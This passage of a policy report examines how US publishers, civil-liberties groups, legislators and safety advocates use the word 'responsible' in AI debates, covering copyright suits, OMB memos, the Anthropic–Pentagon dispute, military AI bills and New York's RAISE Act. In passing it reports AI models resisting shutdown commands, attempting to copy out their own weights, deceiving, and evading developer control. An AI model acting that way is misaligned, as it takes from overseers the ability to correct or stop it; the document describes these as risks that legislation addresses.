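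Danielle Coffey, the Alliance's president, said in the same announcement that the industry was "not anti-AI" and wanted AI "built responsibly, providing return to the quality content that fuels its intelligence". That is about as close as the campaign came to defining responsible developers as those who give something back to the people whose work they use.

The "Stop AI Theft" ad performs all four of Entman's functions. The problem is that someone is taking content, and the cause is Big Tech, which takes it without paying. The moral judgement is that this is stealing and un-American, and the remedy is for Washington to compel payment. Calling the practice theft also assumes that training on copyrighted work is illegal, which judges were still trying to decide. The reassuring word "responsible" appears in the campaign's name and web address, but in none of the rather angry slogans that reporters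 quoted.

None of the three demands concerns catastrophic risk. The publishers asked for payment in all the ads, even under the headline "Keep Watch on AI", which a safety advocate could have written.

### What the Alliance told the White House

Three weeks earlier, on 14 March, the News/Media Alliance had responded to the Trump administration's request for ideas for an AI Action Plan. The headline of its press release called for "Responsible AI Innovation" through the protection of intellectual property. In the submission, *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), the Alliance declared its support for "responsible AI development" but added that publishers should not have to subsidise it, any more than cloud providers should have to give away computing power. The comparison is only partly fair. Two companies cannot use the same server at once,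 but copying does not use up an article, so a publisher loses money only if AI products take away its readers or its chance to sell a licence. The Alliance says both are happening.

The submission also shows that the Alliance wanted less from the government than the ads suggested. The ads told readers to make Washington act, but in the submission the Alliance said that copyright law "does not require revision" and that disputes over training were best left to the courts. It asked officials to encourage voluntary licensing and reasonable disclosure, and to oppose foreign "opt-out" systems, under which developers may copy a work unless its owner objects. The apparent contradiction makes sense if the Alliance was mainly trying to prevent an exemption that would let AI companies use news content for free. An Alliance vice president told WNA News of rumours in Washington that the administration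 would take dramatic action to do this, and a campaign to "make Big Tech pay" was a good way to make such an exemption embarrassing.

The Alliance mentioned safety twice in the ten pages, both times in passing. It noted that anonymous bots, programs that copy web pages in bulk, have implications for "security and safety", and in its conclusion it supported "potential risk-based frameworks" without describing any.

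In October 2025 the News/Media Alliance wrote to the White House again. Its *Response to the Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) used "responsible" in a second, more technical sense. Under the heading "Responsible Crawling" it asked for rules that would make bots disclose who runs them and why. It reported that 13.3 percent of visits by AI bots were bypassing the file that lists what bots may copy from a website. The Alliance also supported clearer rules on who is liable for what AI systems do, and cited a Senate bill to deny AI companies the legal immunity that internet platforms have for their users' posts. This came closest to a safety demand, since liability can make a developer more careful about any harm, but the Alliance argued for it on the grounds of consumer protection and confidence in AI products.

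Artists used "responsible" in a similar way. The Human Artistry Campaign began with more than 40 music and arts organisations. Its founding aim, which went beyond payment, was for AI to support human culture and not "replace or erode it", according to a Variety report that Currier reposted in *Jim Aswad, Variety; AI and Copyright*. Its best-known campaign, "Stealing Isn't Innovation", followed in January 2026 and was narrower. Actors, writers and musicians including Cyndi Lauper and R.E.M. signed a declaration praising the companies that have taken "the responsible, ethical route" of "licensing deals and partnerships" (Complete Music Update, 2026). Whereas publishers had used the word for a kind of AI they hoped to see, the artists applied it to companies that had already paid, a standard that a developer could meet with a full set of licences and no safety testing.

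### Fair use and the market for licences

American copyright law allows people to copy protected work without permission if the copying is "fair use". Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. The first factor favors "transformative" copying, which serves a new purpose instead of substituting for the original. AI developers say training is transformative because a model learns patterns from text and does not republish it. Publishers answer that the finished product competes with them, because people who read an AI summary of a news story have less reason to visit the newspaper's website.

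The Alliance keeps counting licensing deals because they bear on the fourth factor. It reported over 100 in March 2025 and over 150 in October. If developers commonly buy licences to train on articles, a developer who trains without one deprives the owner of a fee, and a court can treat that as harm to a market. Each deal is therefore evidence for other publishers as well as income for the one that signs it. IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech's Alleged AI Copyright Theft* (2026) reports the same argument from the artists, who pointed to existing deals as proof that such a market is viable.

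Developers object that this is circular, because an owner can lose a licence fee only if the copier needed a licence, which is the question in dispute. The objection is logically sound, but judges still have to decide which markets belong to the owner, and it is harder to dismiss a market as imaginary when companies are already spending money in it. Courts have ruled both ways.

### The case for training freely

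OpenAI and Google had sent the White House letters in March 2025, asking it to let them train on copyrighted material. OpenAI argued that this was a matter of national security, because Chinese developers would use everything they could find and American companies would fall behind if they could not do the same. Google defended fair use and exceptions for text and data mining, partly to avoid long and unpredictable negotiations with rights holders.

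The Alliance replied that American companies could compete without breaking American law. Seven conservative groups were blunter in a July 2025 letter, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Addendum to Too Big to Prosecute?* (2025), that complained of "phony national security concerns". They also cited a poll of Trump voters, published by the Human Artistry Campaign, in which 87 percent said developers should get permission before training commercial systems on creative work. An advocacy group's poll about permission was likely to produce a high figure, but it was useful for showing Republicans that people outside the newspaper business also cared about the issue.

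The security argument works best against a ban on training, or against a rule requiring permission from millions of separate owners. It is weaker against a requirement to pay, since AI companies already pay for chips, electricity and staff, and no one calls those expenses a threat to national security. Ross Intelligence, a defunct legal-research company, still made the argument in court. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026), Ross told an appeals court that Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon confirmed how much the government depends on AI models, and therefore on training data. The court ruled against Ross six months later.

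Digital-rights groups have a different objection that is harder for publishers to answer because it starts from their own complaint about monopoly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) accepts that large technology companies take money from publishers, but says that "competition problems need to be fixed with competition law, not copyright". EFF was writing about laws that charge platforms for linking to news, which it believes strengthen the largest platforms because smaller rivals can't afford to pay for links. The same reasoning applies to AI training. If a developer needs a licence for every source, Google can afford them and a university laboratory probably cannot. The Library Copyright Alliance's *LCA Comments on Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes a similar position, asking that courts treat the use of content as AI input as fair use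 and refuse to enforce licence terms that take fair-use rights away.

The Alliance says smaller firms are often the ones experimenting with licences, and gives the example of ProRata, an AI search company that shares credit with its sources and had signed up more than 700 publications. ProRata shows that a small company can license enough news to run a search engine, but training a large general model takes far more text, so the example only partly answers EFF's worry about new entrants. EFF and the publishers largely agree on the campaign's third demand, action against monopolies.

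### What the courts did

Before the ads appeared, a US court had already ruled in favor of a copyright holder. In February 2025, a federal judge in Delaware held that Ross had infringed copyright when it trained a legal search tool on material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' database. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not* (2025) describes the ruling as the first time a US court had reached a conclusion on fair use and AI training data.

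Two Californian rulings in June 2025 went mostly the other way. In authors' case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains. Meta won the second case because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both decisions depended on the facts of each case. The US Copyright Office had likewise reported that May that some training would qualify as fair use and some would not.

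Anthropic settled its case for $1.5 billion, and Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, dates the court's approval to July 2026. Judge Alsup had already ruled that the training was lawful, and the company's legal exposure came from the pirated copies, so Mills reads too much into the sum by treating it as a benchmark for unlicensed training.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, an appeals court, upheld the decision against Ross. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court found 2,243 Westlaw headnotes, the short summaries that editors attach to court opinions, original enough for copyright protection, and rejected fair use because Ross had built a competitor to Westlaw. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for a copyright owners' association, is hopeful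 that the ruling will count against generative AI companies. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case. A chatbot that summarises news resembles Ross's tool more closely than a model that writes computer code does, so news publishers have better reason than most copyright holders to like the ruling.

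The publishers' own main case is still undecided. More than a dozen publishers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, and the companies have asked the judge to rule for them without a trial. The Copyright Alliance (2026), the association for which Madigan wrote, filed a brief against the companies in October. Editor and Publisher's *News/Media Alliance files amicus brief in news publisher suits* reports that the News/Media Alliance filed another with ProPublica and two associations representing journalists and newspapers.

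### What Congress and the White House did

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, included neither the copyright exemption that publishers feared nor the licensing policy they had requested. At the launch, President Trump said that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book their systems learn from. In its October letter, the Alliance quoted a more favorable line from the same speech, about the need for "smart" rules.

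Congress has considered bills on disclosing training data, but none had passed when the Alliance wrote that letter. The Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, which Adam Schiff introduced in 2024, would make developers send the Copyright Office a summary of the copyrighted works in their training data before releasing a model. Senator Peter Welch's TRAIN Act would let copyright owners use a subpoena to find out whether a developer had trained on their work. Its full name, the Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act, uses "responsibility" in a sense close to the publishers' own. Both bills were first introduced before the campaign began.

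The Alliance has since put most of its effort into a narrower measure, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which two Republicans and a Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026. Under the bill, as described in Stan's *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), a stealth bot is one that visits a website without first disclosing its identity and how the content will be used, such as for search or AI training. The bill would ban using such bots in ways likely to damage or burden a site, and disguising a bot as a human visitor for use with generative AI. The Federal Trade Commission could seek up to $53,000 per violation, and state attorneys general could also sue.

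In late September executives from more than 300 publishers went to Washington to promote the bill. Mike Reed, the head of USA Today Co, told Guaglione that publishers deserved "attribution, control, and fair compensation" (*Condé Nast, Hearst among 300 media execs to push federal 'bad bots'*, 2026). The bill would give them some control, but it would not require anyone to credit or pay for an article. A publisher who can identify a bot can block it, and can then offer to sell its operator access. On 18 November Senators Roger Wicker and Ben Ray Luján introduced a Senate version, with a letter of support from 131 organisations, according to the News/Media Alliance's *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill* (2026). New York had passed its own law on stealth crawlers in June.

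Very little of this can be traced to the ads. The judges ruled on evidence about particular products, and one of them ruled before the campaign began. The exemption that publishers feared was not adopted, but film studios, book publishers, songwriters and conservative groups were also lobbying against it, and no official has credited the ads. The bot bill is the outcome most likely to be linked to the campaign, because the organisation that ran the campaign also organised the lobbying. But the bill's content is closer to the "Responsible Crawling" passage of the October letter than to any of the three demands, and the Alliance was already bringing publishers to Washington every year.

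The campaign also did not visibly set back the safety advocates. Publishers ran it in their own advertising space, which they would hardly have given to a campaign about escaped AI, and no safety provision is known to have been dropped in favor of the bot bill. The bill's disclosure rule might even be somewhat useful to people who worry about AI agents acting unnoticed online, although a model that had evaded its developer's control would be unlikely to identify itself honestly.

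## Civil-liberties groups: rules for government and military use of AI

American civil-liberties groups want rules for AI, mostly for the government's own use of it. They usually ask for "rights" and "accountability" and only occasionally use "responsible", unlike news publishers, who put the word in the name of their campaign.

### When the groups say "responsible"

In 2020 the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 200 national organisations, and its allies published civil-rights principles for technology. Most of the headings are blunt demands, such as "End High-Tech Profiling". The word "responsible" appears in the heading "Define Responsible Use of Personal Information and Enhance Individual Rights", where it refers to a limit that has yet to be defined.

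The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has promoted the Universal Guidelines for AI since 2018. They set out rights, obligations and prohibitions, including a "Right to Human Determination" and a ban on secret profiling. One guideline, the termination obligation, would require an institution to shut down an AI system that humans could no longer control. Safety advocates want much the same thing, so some civil-liberties groups share their concern about loss of control.

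The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) is more comfortable with the companies' word, "responsible". In 2024 it published a report on how federal purchasing could "Support Responsible AI Use". The word suits advice better than accusation, and much of CDT's work is advising agencies on procedure.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) often goes to court, where it needs a legal right to enforce and can't rely on an argument that AI was used irresponsibly. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after facial recognition software matched his licence photo to a shoplifter. The ACLU sued, and under a 2024 settlement the city's police may no longer arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition result.

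Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) give campaigners similar advice in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*. They studied 43 disputes in which people made specific demands of those who build or use AI, and found that institutions often deny responsibility, play down the harm, avoid scrutiny or make a concession to gain time. They recommend that challengers invoke procedural rights rather than treat the dispute as purely technical. This seems sensible, since an agency can answer a complaint about accuracy by buying better software. But they chose well-documented cases, so the study cannot show how often the advice works.

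### The 2024 rules for federal agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, can set rules for federal agencies without a new law. In 2022 the White House published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which set out five non-binding principles. In 2023 the Leadership Conference and other groups urged President Biden to make agencies follow it. His executive order on AI that October told OMB to write binding rules, and OMB issued them in March 2024 as memorandum M-24-10.

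The memo put the riskier uses of AI into two categories, which could overlap. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision that significantly affected someone's civil rights, privacy, equal opportunities or access to government services. It was "safety-impacting" if it could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

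An agency that used safety-impacting or rights-impacting AI had until 1 December 2024 to adopt minimum practices or stop using the system. It had to assess the likely benefits and risks, test the system in realistic conditions, get an independent evaluation, monitor the results, train the staff and tell the public in plain language what the system did. For rights-impacting AI it also had to check for discrimination, consult the communities affected, notify people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, and offer human review. Vice President Kamala Harris gave the example of a veterans' hospital, which would have to show that a diagnostic tool did not produce racially biased diagnoses.

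These practices gave the groups much of what they had wanted from the Blueprint, which had already called for protection from discrimination, notice and a human alternative. But an agency's own chief AI officer could waive a practice, for instance if it would seriously impede critical operations, and the memo did not apply to national security systems. Biden issued a separate framework for those in October 2024. Patrick Toomey of the ACLU said it did not go nearly far enough to protect people from "dangerous and unaccountable AI systems", and objected that security agencies would be policing themselves.

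OMB put "Responsible Acquisition" in the title of a companion memo on AI, M-24-18. The strength of both memos came from their content rather than the title, because they specified minimum practices, a deadline and what would happen if an agency missed it.

### What survived in 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced both memos with M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it. M-25-21 merged the two categories into one, "high-impact AI", and gave agencies another year to comply.

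| Minimum practice | 2024, rights-impacting AI | 2025, high-impact AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Impact assessment and testing before use** | Required | Required |
| **Monitoring, trained staff, human oversight** | Required | Required |
| **Human review for people who appeal** | Required | Required |
| **Consultation** | Communities affected | Users and the public, where appropriate |
| **Checks for discrimination** | Required | No separate requirement |
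| **Notice to people harmed by a decision** | Required | No separate requirement |
| **Choice of a human instead of AI** | Where practicable | No requirement |

The new memos kept more of the earlier policy than the change of president would suggest. CDT's analysts saw considerable bipartisan agreement in them but doubted how well agencies would carry them out. Impact assessments still had to cover privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Dropping the requirement to notify people may be the most damaging change, because people cannot appeal a decision by software if they don't know software was involved. Some states have passed laws against discrimination by AI, but those laws do not govern federal agencies. In July 2025 President Trump also issued an order against "woke AI", which required agencies to buy models that were truthful and ideologically neutral.

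The memos addressed catastrophic risk only indirectly. The 2024 version classed AI that controlled a power grid or handled dangerous biological agents as safety-impacting, so it covered some very deadly accidents. It did not cover a company that trained a dangerous model, because OMB's rules govern what agencies use and buy. Another part of the same executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, and the reporting requirement lapsed, whereas most of the minimum practices survived in the new memos. Protections against catastrophic risk therefore shrank more than those for civil liberties, but neither concern had displaced the other, since Biden had advanced both in one order and Trump's revocation put both at risk.

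### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The OMB memos exempt national security systems, so limits on military AI depend more on the Pentagon's internal directives and its suppliers' contracts. Anthropic's contract was unusually restrictive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

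On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered it to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. In a passage of his memorandum on the meaning of "Responsible AI", he called for "hard-nosed realism" and for models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Under the Pentagon's ethical principles of 2020, "responsible" had meant that staff exercise appropriate judgement and care. Hegseth used the same label to oppose restrictions that companies had adopted in the name of responsible AI.

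Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. The deadline was 5:01 p.m. that Friday, according to *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026), a client note from the law firm Venable. Anthropic refused on Thursday. Hegseth then announced on social media that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "supply chain risk", a designation the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

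The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's restrictions were unnecessary because existing law and military policy already covered both uses, as Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance* explains. By that argument, the restrictions would not have constrained the Pentagon any further. Its stronger objection was to giving a supplier a veto. In court, government lawyers claimed that Anthropic might cut off its service at any time because of its "ideological" views, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports. A commander can reasonably worry about software that a company could withdraw during a war. But military policy is a poor substitute for a contract, since the Pentagon can rewrite it. On 5 June Trump ordered it to rewrite Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons.

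Anthropic's two restrictions were also narrower than the publicity suggested. In June Bloomberg asked Amodei about Claude's reported role in military targeting and about a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International says killed 156 people, including 120 children. He replied that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that such a use would not have violated the company's red lines. Anthropic had ruled out weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved, but not helping people choose targets.

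### Two courts, two answers

According to its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) sued in two places because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked one of the designations in March and struck it down on 27 August. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which it would hardly have done if it really feared sabotage.

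The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April it refused to suspend the second designation, though it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude was a risk to the department's information systems.

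For now the Pentagon has what it wanted, and it says it has stopped using Anthropic's products. Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling, and *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic was considering its options.

OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the April ruling "a resounding victory for military readiness". The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, took the other side after the September decision. It warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that more kinds of conduct can now make a supplier a "risk", which leaves contractors uncertain. Lin mentioned in March that many outside briefs described harm to the public interest, including a chilling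 effect on open discussion of AI safety. Anthropic also took the dispute to Congress, listing "acceptable use policy" among its lobbying topics for the first quarter, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

The dispute counts against the view that corporate responsibility is always ethics washing, because Anthropic lost a contract worth an estimated $200 million over two promises. But it also shows how little one supplier's promise can achieve. The Pentagon went to Anthropic's competitors, and the clause in Anthropic's former contract gives no protection to Americans whom the military might want to watch.

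### Two bills for military AI

Several Democratic senators tried to put such limits into law. Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S.4656) on 2 June. Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the senior Democrats on the defence spending and armed services panels, introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (S.4707) on 8 June. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) reports that the Anthropic dispute prompted Coons and Reed to write their bill.

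| | S.4707 (Coons and Reed) | S.4656 (Gillibrand) |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated policy** | Use AI as much as practicable, under rigorous human oversight | AI may support accountable human judgement but not replace it |
| **Nuclear weapons** | AI may not decide to launch | AI may not select targets or carry out a launch |
| **Autonomous weapons** | Allowed after review, with "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Banned apart from a short list of mostly defensive uses, unless Congress approves a named system |
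| **Surveillance at home** | No tracking or profiling without a warrant, with an exception for activities that follow applicable law | No identifying, tracking, scoring or watchlisting of Americans without express legal authority and a documented reason |
| **Dangerous model behaviour** | The Pentagon tests its own systems for unexpected behaviour | AI developers report it to the Pentagon |

Under S.4707, an under secretary would review each weapon before development and again before use, and each approval would last three years. Operators would need a way to switch off a system that misbehaved. The bill also sorts weapons and other AI into two risk levels, but the only duty it attaches to either level is a privacy assessment for higher-risk AI other than weapons. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026),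 nevertheless says that oversight will rise with the risk.

Some of the exceptions are generous. The Secretary of Defense could waive the reviews for a weapon that no human continuously monitors, after judging it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, if none of the congressional defence committees objected within 30 days. The ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgement would still apply, but the bill does not define "appropriate". The surveillance ban exempts activities "conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law", and Pentagon lawyers could argue that this allows much of what "any lawful use" would.

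Gillibrand's bill is stricter. Before the military used AI to support lethal targeting, for example, an official at under secretary level or above would have to confirm in writing that the department had done the required testing, legal review and planning for failures. The department would have to identify the people accountable for each such use and, except in extraordinary circumstances, notify Congress 15 days before it began. The Secretary could field an autonomous weapon outside the permitted list only if Congress passed a resolution naming that system, and the permission would lapse after three years. The department also could not use AI to analyze commercially available data if the main purpose was to get around constitutional or legal limits on collecting it.

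The sponsors of S.4707 say that oversight "is not a brake on adoption" but makes confident adoption possible, and Microsoft justifies its internal rules in much the same way. The word "responsible" evidently helps win support for a bill whose first instruction to the Pentagon is to use more AI. The word also has a practical meaning in the bill, which requires staff to remain "responsible" for developing and using AI systems, but S.4656 sets out that kind of accountability in more detail without using the label.

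Adam Schiff's Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), would give the phrase "responsible AI" legal force. It would require AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's 2022 Responsible AI strategy as it stood on 1 January 2025. Because the bill fixes that date, a later defense secretary could not weaken the legal standard by rewriting the strategy.

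### Where catastrophic risk appears

Of the two bills, only Gillibrand's deals with the risks frontier models themselves may pose. Companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model's weights, including an attempt by the model to copy itself out. They would have seven days to report newly discovered deceptive behaviour, abilities related to chemical or biological weapons, or automated research towards more powerful AI. The Pentagon would notify Congress within a week. These dangers are close to those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and early notice would at least let the government start asking questions. But the duty would come from a contract clause, so it would not apply to developers that do no work for the Pentagon.

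The Coons–Reed bill bars AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon and requires tests for "unanticipated emergent behavior". Both provisions could help prevent a catastrophe, but the bill doesn't address models that escape control or help terrorists make a pathogen. Reed knows about these dangers, since he and colleagues from both parties published a framework on extreme risks from advanced AI in 2024, according to *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026). He may have kept the two subjects separate because the framework concerned AI developers and this bill concerns the Pentagon.

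The Senate Armed Services Committee chose the Coons–Reed version. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Republican majority accepted most of its language into the annual defence policy bill, which the committee finished on 10 June. The committee added a repository for recording system failures and near misses. It left out Gillibrand's ban on nuclear targeting by AI, and the bill's limits on domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals. The committee also assigned the testing of these systems to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds.

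The committee had reason to prefer the Coons–Reed text, which came from its own senior Democrat and directed the Pentagon to do what Republicans already wanted. That explanation is simpler than a trade in which the "responsible" bill crowded out the one on dangerous models. The timing fits a trade, but nobody has produced a record of one.

Neither bill has become law. S.4707 and S.4656 both went to the Armed Services Committee, and any of their contents are now most likely to pass through the defence policy bill. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of that bill, but the Senate's had got no further than committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The House Armed Services Committee's draft left more to the Pentagon's discretion, according to Liang, and mainly required it to update its directive.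 The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, has asked for "robust guardrails" in the final text. Negotiators from the two chambers will decide how much of the Senate committee's language the Pentagon has to follow.

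## Safety advocates: Americans for Responsible Innovation and New York's RAISE Act

Two of the best-known American efforts by safety advocates have "responsible" in their names, and neither name suggests catastrophe. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is an advocacy group that works on AI policy, and the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York law on frontier models. ARI uses the word for almost anything that could go wrong with AI, from biased software to models that resist being switched off. The New York legislators applied it to a handful of companies and to disasters that kill dozens of people or more.

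### The case for a broad name

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded ARI in late 2023. *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (Carson and Gastfriend, March 2024) sets out three areas of work: current harms, such as algorithmic bias and election interference; national security, including export controls and American competitiveness; and "emerging risks", which they describe as threats that have only begun to appear but may develop unpredictably as AI improves. Catastrophic risk belongs in the third area, although the statement does not use the words "catastrophe" or "extinction".

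A broad name accurately describes this range. ARI opposes selling advanced chips to China, for example, and many people who have never worried about extinction have strong views on that. The name also helps with recruitment. ARI's principles include "maintaining America's lead" as well as avoiding regulatory capture, so a Republican who finds talk of runaway machines absurd can still work with the group. The name could become a coalition magnet. Benford's finding about nuclear disarmament activists is another reason not to mention mass death in the name.

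The word "innovation" in ARI's name pre-empts the charge that the group is hostile to technology, but the other side uses the word too. Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, calls the two camps in the elections "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". The pro-innovation groups want lighter regulation, so a reader who knew only those labels would mistake ARI for one of them.

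Critics could also argue that the name hides what the group's donors mainly care about. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $3 million over two years for ARI. Its *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* lists the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence" and doesn't mention bias or elections. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker wrote that AI policy funding was limited by a shortage of opportunities that look "high-impact from an AI GCR [global catastrophic risk] perspective", not by a shortage of money.

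ARI answers that it takes no money from for-profit corporations or from outside the United States, and that it runs "fully independently of our donors". Its website lists its main supporters, including the Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action and the two founders themselves. In October 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) also publicised a Palisade Research finding that some AI models, in some cases, resisted shutdown commands 97 percent of the time. Open Philanthropy has said that many of its AI policy grantees do not particularly share its concern about catastrophe, so readers can't infer what ARI's staff believe from a grant alone.

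ARI seems to understate its funders' worries about catastrophe rather than hide them, since anybody can look up the grant. "Emerging risks" is a mild term for what the donor had in mind, and ARI's website lists its supporters without amounts, so a congressional aide who read only that page could not tell how much of the budget came from these funders. Carson's other job further complicates ARI's claim of independence. He also leads and speaks for Public First Action, a nonprofit that received $20 million from Anthropic in early 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The two organisations are separate, and ARI's ban on corporate money still holds.

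### What the RAISE Act required

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, which the New York legislature passed in June 2025. None of the six section headings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* mentions education, so the word was probably chosen to complete the acronym.

On the day the Senate voted, Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, asked whether parents would let a child ride in a car without a seatbelt or airbags. The comparison suits a product safety bill but fits this one badly, because a chatbot that harmed one child would have been far below the Act's threshold of "critical harm". The *Guide to the RAISE Act*, written for a general audience, explains this as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a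 frontier model causes or materially enables. The harm might come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model doing something that would be a crime if a human did it.

The Act as passed applied to "large developers", which, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such training. A frontier model was generally one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a computing cost above $100 million.

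Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025) and IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describe what these companies had to do:

- write a safety and security protocol before releasing a model, give it to the authorities and review it every year;
- put safeguards in place against unreasonable risks of critical harm;
- keep a model off the market if releasing it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
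- tell the state about safety incidents within 72 hours.

The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Most of this resembles the voluntary frameworks that companies such as Anthropic already had. The ban on release was different because a developer that fully followed its own protocol could still break the ban, and would have been responsible for the risk, if the protocol was too weak.

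MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the bill, as introduced, would have required large developers to hire outside auditors and protected employees who reported dangers. Neither provision survived. An early passage in the New York State Senate text would also have required testing for whether a model could "evade the control" of its developer or user, or help to build another frontier model, in ways that raised the risk of critical harm. Bills about "responsible" AI rarely address loss of control so directly. The same passage required each developer to name senior staff "responsible" for compliance, so that a regulator would know whom to contact.

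### The governor's rewrite

In New York a governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. City & State (2025) described Governor Kathy Hochul's proposed amendments as "a complete rewrite" and linked them to the wishes of wealthy AI developers. Talks stalled because Hochul treated the proposal as her best offer. Legislative leaders then got parts of it strengthened, and Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. Hochul wrote on X that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI" and that she does.

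Hochul had therefore signed a text that she had already arranged to replace. The amendment passed its second chamber on 11 March 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's client note. The amendment repealed the whole article and replaced it with a new one under the same title, "Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

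| | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who has the main duties** | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| **Harm covered** | "Critical harm", from 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | "Catastrophic risk", a term from California's law, where it starts at about 50 deaths or $1 billion |
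| **Release of a dangerous model** | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No such ban |
| **Reports of safety incidents** | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| **Highest penalties** | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Enforcement** | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

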